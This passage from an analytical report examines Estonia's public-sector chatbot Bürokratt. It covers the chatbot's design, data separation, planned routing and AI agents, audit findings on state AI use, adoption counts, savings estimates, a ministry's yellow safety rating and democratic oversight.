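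The back room is a good safeguard, but it cannot protect what people type before they enter it, and someone describing a problem may well include a personal identification code or a medical condition. It also requires a human to take over whenever personal data comes up, so Bürokratt cannot be the assistant originally envisioned, which would know the user's situation and complete the task. RIA will eventually have to let software handle personal data in the back room or give up much of the plan.

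At the end of a conversation, the user can leave a comment and rate how likely they are to recommend the service. Staff review conversations as they come in and, when an answer was wrong, correct the material it was based on.

### Who runs it and who holds the data

RIA writes the software and provides technical support. Each agency runs its own copy on infrastructure it manages, for example in the State Cloud, a shared government hosting service. RIA and the state's IT centre provide Bürokratt in the State Cloud under a cooperation agreement of May 2023, according to *Kinnituskiri* (2025), a letter from RIA to the centre.

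Each agency also decides what material its chatbot learns from, and RIA has no central access to that material. Conversations stay separate too, so a person's questions to the police are not stored with their questions to the tax authority. This separation makes it hard to evaluate the network as a whole. In *Algoritmi kasutuse ülevaade*, RIA explains that it cannot calculate the agencies' total savings in time and money because of legal obstacles and scattered data.

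RIA did not name the language model on the form, but when explaining how such models are trained, it linked to OpenAI's page on GPT-4. (The link contains a tag that ChatGPT adds to the addresses it gives out, so whoever completed the form probably used ChatGPT.) If Bürokratt did use GPT-4, users' questions and the retrieved passages went to servers outside the State Cloud, since OpenAI did not let customers run that model themselves. The documents and the stored conversations could still remain with the agency.

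### Routing between agencies

On the form, RIA said Bürokratt's purpose was to send people automatically to the right agency's chatbot, but it also listed automatic routing among the next steps. So the network's main function did not yet exist at the start of 2025.

RIA planned to build it in two stages. In the first, an agency could forward a conversation that belonged elsewhere. If the man on id.ee went on to ask about his motor vehicle tax, an agent could pass the conversation to the tax authority, so he would not have to start again on another website. In the second stage, a central classifier, a program that sorts questions by agency, would do this without the agent. It would identify the question as one about tax, and the network would pass it to the tax authority's chatbot.

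The 2025 roadmap included this classifier, the language model with retrieval, and a knowledge base that all the chatbots could share. Routing works best for questions that clearly belong to one public body. Parents of a newborn may need to register the birth, claim benefits and find a nursery place, which can involve several bodies. To handle all of that in one conversation, the network would have to divide the request, consult each body and combine the answers, which is much harder than choosing where to send a question.

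It is doubtful whether automatic routing works yet. According to the OECD entry, which an analyst updated on 24 November 2026, people "are directed automatically to the appropriate source". But RIA's *Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) describes only finding information about public services and handing people to a customer service representative, and Apolitical still places the classifier on the roadmap. RIA would have good reason to announce the feature if it worked, so its description is the better guide.

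| Function | State in late 2026 | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers about an agency's services | Working | On the websites of participating agencies |
| Answers written by a language model from retrieved documents | Partly working | Began on id.ee; other agencies are switching |
| Handover to a human | Working | When the chatbot gets stuck or the user asks |
| Personal matters after login | Partly working | A human does the work, without the chatbot |
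| Forwarding a conversation to another agency | Planned | RIA's next step in early 2025; not in its June 2026 description |
| Automatic routing by a central classifier | Planned | Working according to the OECD entry, but not in RIA's description |
| Applications, bookings and payments by the assistant | Planned | Depends on AI agents, on the roadmap from 2026 |
| Voice and sign language | Planned | Part of the 2020 vision |
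| Conversations that the state begins | Planned | Reminders of deadlines, for example |
| Private and cross-border services | Planned | Includes the link with Finland |

### Risk ratings and safeguards

RIA rated the chance that Bürokratt gives someone wrong information as medium, and the direct effect of such an error on people's rights or equal treatment as low. It reasoned that Bürokratt only informs and directs people, plays no part in official decisions, and leaves them free to ask a human or use another official channel.

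The low rating is too generous for questions where the user may not notice a wrong answer in time. If the chatbot gives a mother the wrong deadline for a benefit and she applies too late, she may lose the money even though no algorithm decided her case. She could have asked a human, but a fluent and confident answer gives her no reason to. The rating is fair for most questions, such as how to install the ID-card software, because the user soon notices if the advice does not work.

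RIA also listed on the form the risks that old documents could produce wrong answers and that the contact details of agency staff could enter the data from public web pages. It planned an application to collect and refresh the material automatically, and would remove any source containing such details from the collection list.

RIA had also completed a data protection impact assessment, an analysis of how a system might harm people's privacy. It had not connected Bürokratt to the data tracker, a service that shows residents who has looked at their personal data and why. Velsberg told Thian that the government had required both the assessment and the connection for all the AI projects it funded since 2019. There may be a good explanation for the missing connection, since human staff consult the state databases in Bürokratt, and those databases may record the access themselves. That explanation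 would no longer hold if the assistant began to look up personal records on its own.

In November 2026 the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs put Bürokratt on the yellow list in its ratings of popular AI applications, along with ChatGPT and Claude. A yellow rating means that people should use an application with caution, according to Деловые ведомости's *Министерство предостерегло от использования трех ИИ-приложений. Bürokratt получил желтую отметку* (2026). The ministry advised against using three other services. Silver Traat, who heads RIA's department for AI and innovation, responded in Äripäev's *Ministeerium* (2026) that a yellow rating did not mean a system was insecure or forbidden. Caution is reasonable advice for any service in which a language model writes the answers, but it is awkward for Bürokratt because the state wants it to be people's main way of contacting the government.

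### AI agents and Aruait

From 2026, the roadmap focuses on AI agents. Each institution or policy area would have its own agent, and the agents would cooperate to file applications or make bookings for people. The government also wants a language model adapted to Estonian.

RIA has a separate project on agents called Aruait, or Reason Reserve in English. RIA's project page, *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, shows that it mainly concerns agents that act for people and businesses, although RIA's short description calls it a way for the public sector to use AI assistants securely. The project covers what a public body should do when one of these outside agents contacts it, whereas Bürokratt is the state's own assistant.

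Suppose a builder's software agent applies to a public body for a permit. The body has to know whom the agent represents, what it may look up and what it may submit. RIA treats these as separate permissions, and even an agent that may file an application could still need the builder's signature. The builder must also be able to withdraw permission, and the body needs a record of what the agent did and on whose authority. The digital identities planned under Eesti.ai deal with how the builder gives the agent its authority, while Aruait deals with how the public body checks it.

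The planners in 2020 imagined people reaching the state through the assistant already on their phone. Aruait would prepare public services for that, and in this respect it is closer to their vision than the chat windows are. If Aruait succeeds, many people may have little need for Bürokratt's own chat window, but their agents would still need the accurate, up-to-date documents that agencies are preparing for Bürokratt.

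Aruait runs from May 2026 to April 2028 with a budget of 1 million euros from the Government Office's innovation fund, part of it EU money. RIA plans to examine existing standards, draw up common requirements and test one service from start to finish, including where a human must step in. As of October 2026, it had not yet set a date for consulting potential suppliers.

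## What auditors, ministries and researchers found

In May 2025 the National Audit Office of Estonia sent parliament an overview of AI in public bodies. The auditors found far fewer working systems than the government's own list suggested, and little sign that the systems saved money. There is less evidence on Bürokratt. The assistant was spreading in 2026, but much more slowly than planned, and the savings officials cited were estimates.

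### The audit of May 2025

The auditors sent a questionnaire to 58 ministries, agencies and other state bodies, and 48 answered. They also read the action plans and interviewed officials at 11 organisations. They did not test any systems, so their results depend on how well each organisation described its own work. They finished in December 2024.

Twenty of the 48 organisations had created AI solutions, and they had fewer than 30 in active use between them. The official list on kratid.ee contained more than 130 solutions from 53 organisations. Nobody had updated it for two or three years, and it still included abandoned systems. Several specialists told the auditors that some entries were not AI, because the software could not learn from data.

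The two counts are not directly comparable, because the list also covers one-off projects and organisations outside the survey, so the gap does not mean that a hundred projects failed. The overview is also inconsistent, with nearly 30 solutions in active use in the main text but about 30 created, most of them still in testing, in the summary. The gap is still a problem for the current action plan, which aims for 300 solutions and takes 130 as its starting point. If officials add new entries without removing those no longer in use, they can reach the target while the number of working systems hardly changes.

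The systems that do work are mostly narrow tools. The Tax and Customs Board uses models to pick out suspicious VAT refunds and image recognition to look for contraband in X-rays. The Environment Agency's software identifies animals in trail-camera photographs and estimates how many live in the area. In each case the agency has plenty of data on one task, and a person can check the result.

Of the 20 organisations that had built a solution, 19 named a lighter staff workload as a benefit, but only nine named cost savings. The auditors concluded that most solutions did not yet offer significant savings, better services or faster decisions. These findings are compatible, because a tool can spare an official some tedious work without reducing the agency's budget.

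### Data, money and skills

Poor data was the most common obstacle. Sixteen of the 20 organisations named it, ahead of funding (13) and a lack of technical knowledge (12). Of all 48 organisations, 38 rated their own data as satisfactory or poor. On the questionnaire, "satisfactory" meant that the data held back many projects. About a third of the 48 did nothing to assess or improve their data.

The auditors' main example is health care, where much of the patient information is free text, which is hard to analyse with software. Large language models have reduced this problem because they process free text well, but they can't supply a missing record or determine which of two conflicting records is right.

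Data protection law also stopped projects, partly because organisations did not know the rules well enough and gave up to be safe. Seven organisations had dropped planned solutions because they lacked money and competence. In a few cases, organisations dropped a project because the model was too inaccurate or because they found that ordinary automation would do the job more cheaply.

EU grants paid for most of the development. They usually cover a system's first version but not its maintenance, which agencies must later pay for from their regular budgets. Many systems on the official list were no longer in use, which the auditors saw as partial confirmation of this problem. They advised organisations to assess before starting whether a system's benefits would at least match the cost of building and maintaining it. Few could do this, because 37 of the 48 organisations had no strategy, plan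 or goals for AI.

The roadmap for shared computing infrastructure, due in September 2023 under the second plan, still did not exist when the auditors finished. The state's IT centre was analysing the matter, but it was unclear whether the analysis would lead to any action. The delay had done little harm, because most systems ran well enough on agencies' existing equipment. The delay will matter more as agencies adopt larger models, which many cannot afford to run.

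Meanwhile, officials had started using commercial AI. Thirty-five organisations used ChatGPT or had used it, compared with ten for Bürokratt, the most widely used Estonian-built solution. The auditors found that 41 organisations used foreign AI products and that 33 had no internal rules for using them safely. A kratt plan that covers only purpose-built solutions leaves out most of this use and the risks that come with it, such as employees pasting confidential data into a chatbot.

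### The missing reports

According to the auditors, the Ministry of Economic Affairs had not prepared an implementation report for any of the three plans. Under the first plan, a steering group was supposed to report every year.

However, the OECD's *National AI Strategy 2.0* (2025), a database entry on the 2022–2023 plan, records that the plan has been evaluated but the results are not public. It also describes annual reports to two other steering groups and a full analysis of actions and outcomes planned for the end.

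There are two likely explanations. The ministry may have evaluated the plan between December 2024, when the auditors finished, and July 2025, the date of the entry. Or officials may have counted internal progress reviews as an evaluation, while the auditors were looking for written reports. Either way, the public cannot see whether the government met the plan's targets, such as ten widely used digital services with an AI component. There seems to be little reason to keep an evaluation secret when the plan is finished and most of its targets were simple counts.

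Estonia's overview was part of a 12-country audit project that the Israeli state auditor coordinated. EUROSAI's combined report, *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), concludes that governments are introducing AI faster than they can prove or compare its effects. Fewer than half of the countries had a clearly defined AI budget, and all were short of AI experts.

### How far Bürokratt has spread

The published counts of Bürokratt's users come from different sources and use different units.

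| Date | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 agencies interested in a chatbot | Computer Weekly |
| December 2024 | 10 organisations using it | National Audit Office of Estonia |
| Early 2025 | 11 institutions using it | RIA, in *Algoritmi kasutuse ülevaade* |
| March 2026 | 22 "service environments" | OECD |
| End of 2026 | 100 institutions (target) | Third AI action plan |

The counts of 10 and 11 are consistent, since one more institution could easily have joined in between. The 22 service environments are harder to interpret because one institution can have several websites. If each environment belonged to a different institution, the number of institutions had doubled in about a year but was still only 22 percent of the target, with nine months left. If some institutions had more than one, the percentage was lower. In 2022 Ott Velsberg told Computer Weekly that he wanted most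 major agencies to join Bürokratt, under a roadmap that ran to 2025.

Estonia also made a commitment to the EU, which the European Commission describes as developing an AI assistant for public services, based on both speech and text, by the end of 2025 with money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund. The text assistant existed by then, but voice was still only a plan in late 2026, so judging by what people can use, Estonia met half of the commitment. The binding terms of the funding may be narrower than the Commission's short description. The 53 million euros that the Commission mentions also covers a project to centralise the state's basic IT services and move them to the cloud, so it is not Bürokratt's budget.

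According to the OECD's entry on Bürokratt, officials attribute the slow progress to the high standards the system has to meet. Estonians are used to good digital services and expect a lot from new ones, and a public system has to set an example in security, data protection and reliability. Meeting these standards can take longer than expected, so officials have to manage expectations.

This is a reasonable defence of a late launch, because a government chatbot that leaked personal data would do more damage than one that arrived two years late. It is less convincing about expectations, because officials had raised them by promising in 2022 an assistant that would take applications and payments by voice. High standards also do not explain why institutions did not want the text version when it was already available to them.

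### Why local governments held back

The target of 100 institutions depends partly on local governments, since the auditors surveyed only 58 ministries and other major state bodies. Estonia has 79 municipalities, and at the start of 2024 only one of them, Viimsi, used Bürokratt. Viru (2024) investigated the reasons in a bachelor's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, *Kohalike omavalitsuste võimekus võtta kasutusele Eesti riiklik juturobot Bürokratt*. Of the 23 municipalities that took part, eight gave half-hour interviews and the other 15 filled in a questionnaire.

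Many municipal respondents had barely heard of Bürokratt. Fifteen rated their knowledge of it on a scale of 0 to 10, averaging 4, and four of them answered 0. None had tried a chatbot before. They saw uses for one, such as answering questions about parking permits and snow clearing, but doubted that it was worth the money. Most considered hosting it in the State Cloud a heavy extra expense, though those in larger municipalities found the cost acceptable. Many were also about to pay for new websites. Staff in small municipalities objected that a robot was no substitute for a person, an argument that is stronger where residents can call someone they know.

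Viru also helped introduce Bürokratt in Rae, a fast-growing municipality of about 23,000 people next to Tallinn. The head of IT and a secretary went through residents' calls and emails to find the most common questions. For each answer, Viru then wrote about 20 versions of the question, including slang and bad grammar, so that the software would recognise them. The municipality signed agreements for hosting, login and cooperation with RIA. At the last step, the team discovered that Bürokratt's code did not work with the municipality's website. The website's supplier could not fix this, so Rae decided to wait until it had a new site.

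The sample is small, and Viru coordinated the Rae project and wrote the survey questions with Bürokratt's product manager. Those ties should have made the thesis more favourable to Bürokratt, so its account of the difficulties is credible. Some of the difficulties have since eased. With retrieval-augmented generation, nobody has to write 20 versions of every question. A municipality still has to pay for hosting, keep its documents up to date and have a website that can display the chat window.

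### The savings estimate

Velsberg set out the financial case in Tech for Good's *Virtual assistants are the future of public services*. Nine agencies received about 630,000 emails a year, and answering each one cost about 4 euros, or 2.5 million euros in total. If a chatbot dealt with 40 percent of them, the saving would be:

$$630{,}000 \times 4 \times 0.40 \approx 1.0 \text{ million euros a year}$$

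Many of these emails went to the wrong place. The Police and Border Guard Board alone redirected more than 42,000 enquiries a year, or about 175 every working day. Velsberg also cited analyses in which chatbots could learn to answer 90 percent of clients' questions, so the 40 percent assumption was cautious by comparison.

In 2022 he told Computer Weekly that the platform would cost a little under 500,000 euros. With savings of 1 million euros a year, it would have paid for itself in six months. By the end of 2024, according to the National Audit Office of Estonia, the state had spent more than 6 million euros on developing Bürokratt. That total includes everything added to the basic platform covered by his figure. At the same rate of savings, it would take six years to recover the money, without counting any further spending.

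The payback period depends heavily on the assumptions. Velsberg told Computer Weekly that answering an enquiry costs 4 to 12 euros. At 12 euros and 40 percent, the nine agencies would save about 3 million euros a year and recover the 6 million in two years. At 4 euros and 10 percent, they would save about 250,000 euros a year and take 24 years to recover the 6 million.

The calculation also leaves several things out:

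- Agencies pay for hosting and for the staff who prepare the material, correct answers and take over conversations.
- The saved time becomes saved money only if an agency employs fewer people or gives them other useful work.
- A chatbot may attract new questions from people who would never have written an email, while others go on writing emails.
- A wrong answer can lead to a second enquiry or a faulty application, which costs more to deal with than the original email.

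The estimate leaves out some things that would strengthen the case for Bürokratt. It covers only nine agencies and puts no value on the time people save by getting an immediate answer.

Velsberg also argued that a year's licences for commercial chatbots at the 20 interested agencies would cost more than building the platform. This was a good argument at a building cost of 500,000 euros. But if the licences cost only slightly more than that, five years of them would have come to about 2.5 million euros, well below what the state spent on Bürokratt. The claim that building was cheaper than buying therefore needs a new calculation, though the state did get something of value in open code that it controls and can connect across agencies.

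Data on actual savings would settle the matter. RIA cannot add up the savings across agencies, but each agency can track its own statistics, and a few large agencies could publish theirs.

### Accuracy and satisfaction

The government's disclosure form for algorithms had fields for the number of people using each system and, where available, measured results. In its answers in *Algoritmi kasutuse ülevaade*, RIA gave the number of institutions but not the number of people or conversations. Under measured results, it listed measures that agencies could use, such as service speed and the percentage of correct answers. It planned to start measuring customer satisfaction in 2025.

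The OECD reports that by March 2026 the Bürokratt team was monitoring how often people contacted institutions and how many questions were answered correctly. Most of the 22 service environments reported positive effects, but the OECD's entry does not include the figures or define a positive effect. The OECD also notes that a correct answer may still leave the user dissatisfied. For example, a user may learn that they have missed a deadline, or receive an accurate paragraph of law that they cannot understand.

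A percentage of correct answers would be useful only if readers also knew who checked the answers and how. Staff who review only conversations that led to complaints will miss errors that nobody noticed. It is better to have someone who knows the rules check every answer in a random sample of conversations against its source. In the National Audit Office of Estonia's survey, such checks were rare for AI systems in general. Eighteen organisations relied on user feedback and 17 on a person checking the results, but only six used independent testing and four carried out regular audits.

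### The yellow rating

The Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs and the state's IT centre published ratings of 14 AI and cloud services in November 2026. According to nra.lv's *Tieslietu ministrija Igaunijā rekomendē izdzēst šīs trīs aplikācijas no telefona* (2026), a Latvian news report, the ratings use traffic-light colours. Green means a service is safe. Yellow means people should check what data they enter, for example because the service may send it outside the EU. Red means the risk is very high and the ministry advises against using the service.

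DeepSeek, Qwen and the lesser-known chatbot platform Botastico were rated red. Justice and Digital Affairs Minister Liisa Pakosta objected to DeepSeek because it processes data in China, under Chinese law, and has provided little information about its security. The main problem with Botastico was missing information, including a general privacy policy.

By these criteria, the yellow rating that Bürokratt shares with ChatGPT and Claude is a warning about the data users type in, not about whether Bürokratt's answers are correct. The rating would make sense if Bürokratt sends questions to a commercial language model abroad, which it may do, judging by RIA's form. RIA's reply in Äripäev that yellow does not mean insecure or forbidden is therefore fair. But the rating puts the state's assistant in the same category as ChatGPT, although better protection of personal data is one of the main reasons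 for a state to build its own.

### Democratic control

França's master's thesis is about who has a say in how Bürokratt develops. It uses the theory of "democratic anchorage", which holds that a network of public and private bodies is legitimate if it has firm ties to elected politicians, the members of the organisations involved, the citizens it affects, and democratic rules. França collected strategies, official web pages, technical reports, academic studies and newspaper articles about Bürokratt from 2020 to 2025, and coded passages by the kind of tie they showed. The questions about citizens, for example, included whether they could obtain information and challenge or influence decisions.

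The ties to elected politicians were the strongest, because ministries sponsored the project and put it in national strategies. Outside organisations appeared mainly as technical partners or adopters, and seldom as representatives of their members. Citizens often appeared as users who would benefit, but much less often as people who could influence or contest how the system was run. The documents mentioned openness and rights, but these seldom led to explicit procedures for debate or objection.

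França studied documents and did not interview users or test the chatbots. Ministries wrote many of these documents, so they probably exaggerate the role of ministers, and they can leave out informal consultation. They are a better guide to whether the public has a formal way to object, because such a procedure is of little use unless it is published.

While Bürokratt only answers questions about ID cards and opening hours, there is a good argument that it needs no more public participation than an agency's telephone line, since voters can hold ministers responsible for both. That argument weakens if Bürokratt becomes the main way of dealing with the state, as the government intends. Someone then has to decide which languages it supports, when users can reach a human and what it may do with their data, and a user who disagrees can currently do little more than leave a bad rating at the end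 of the chat.
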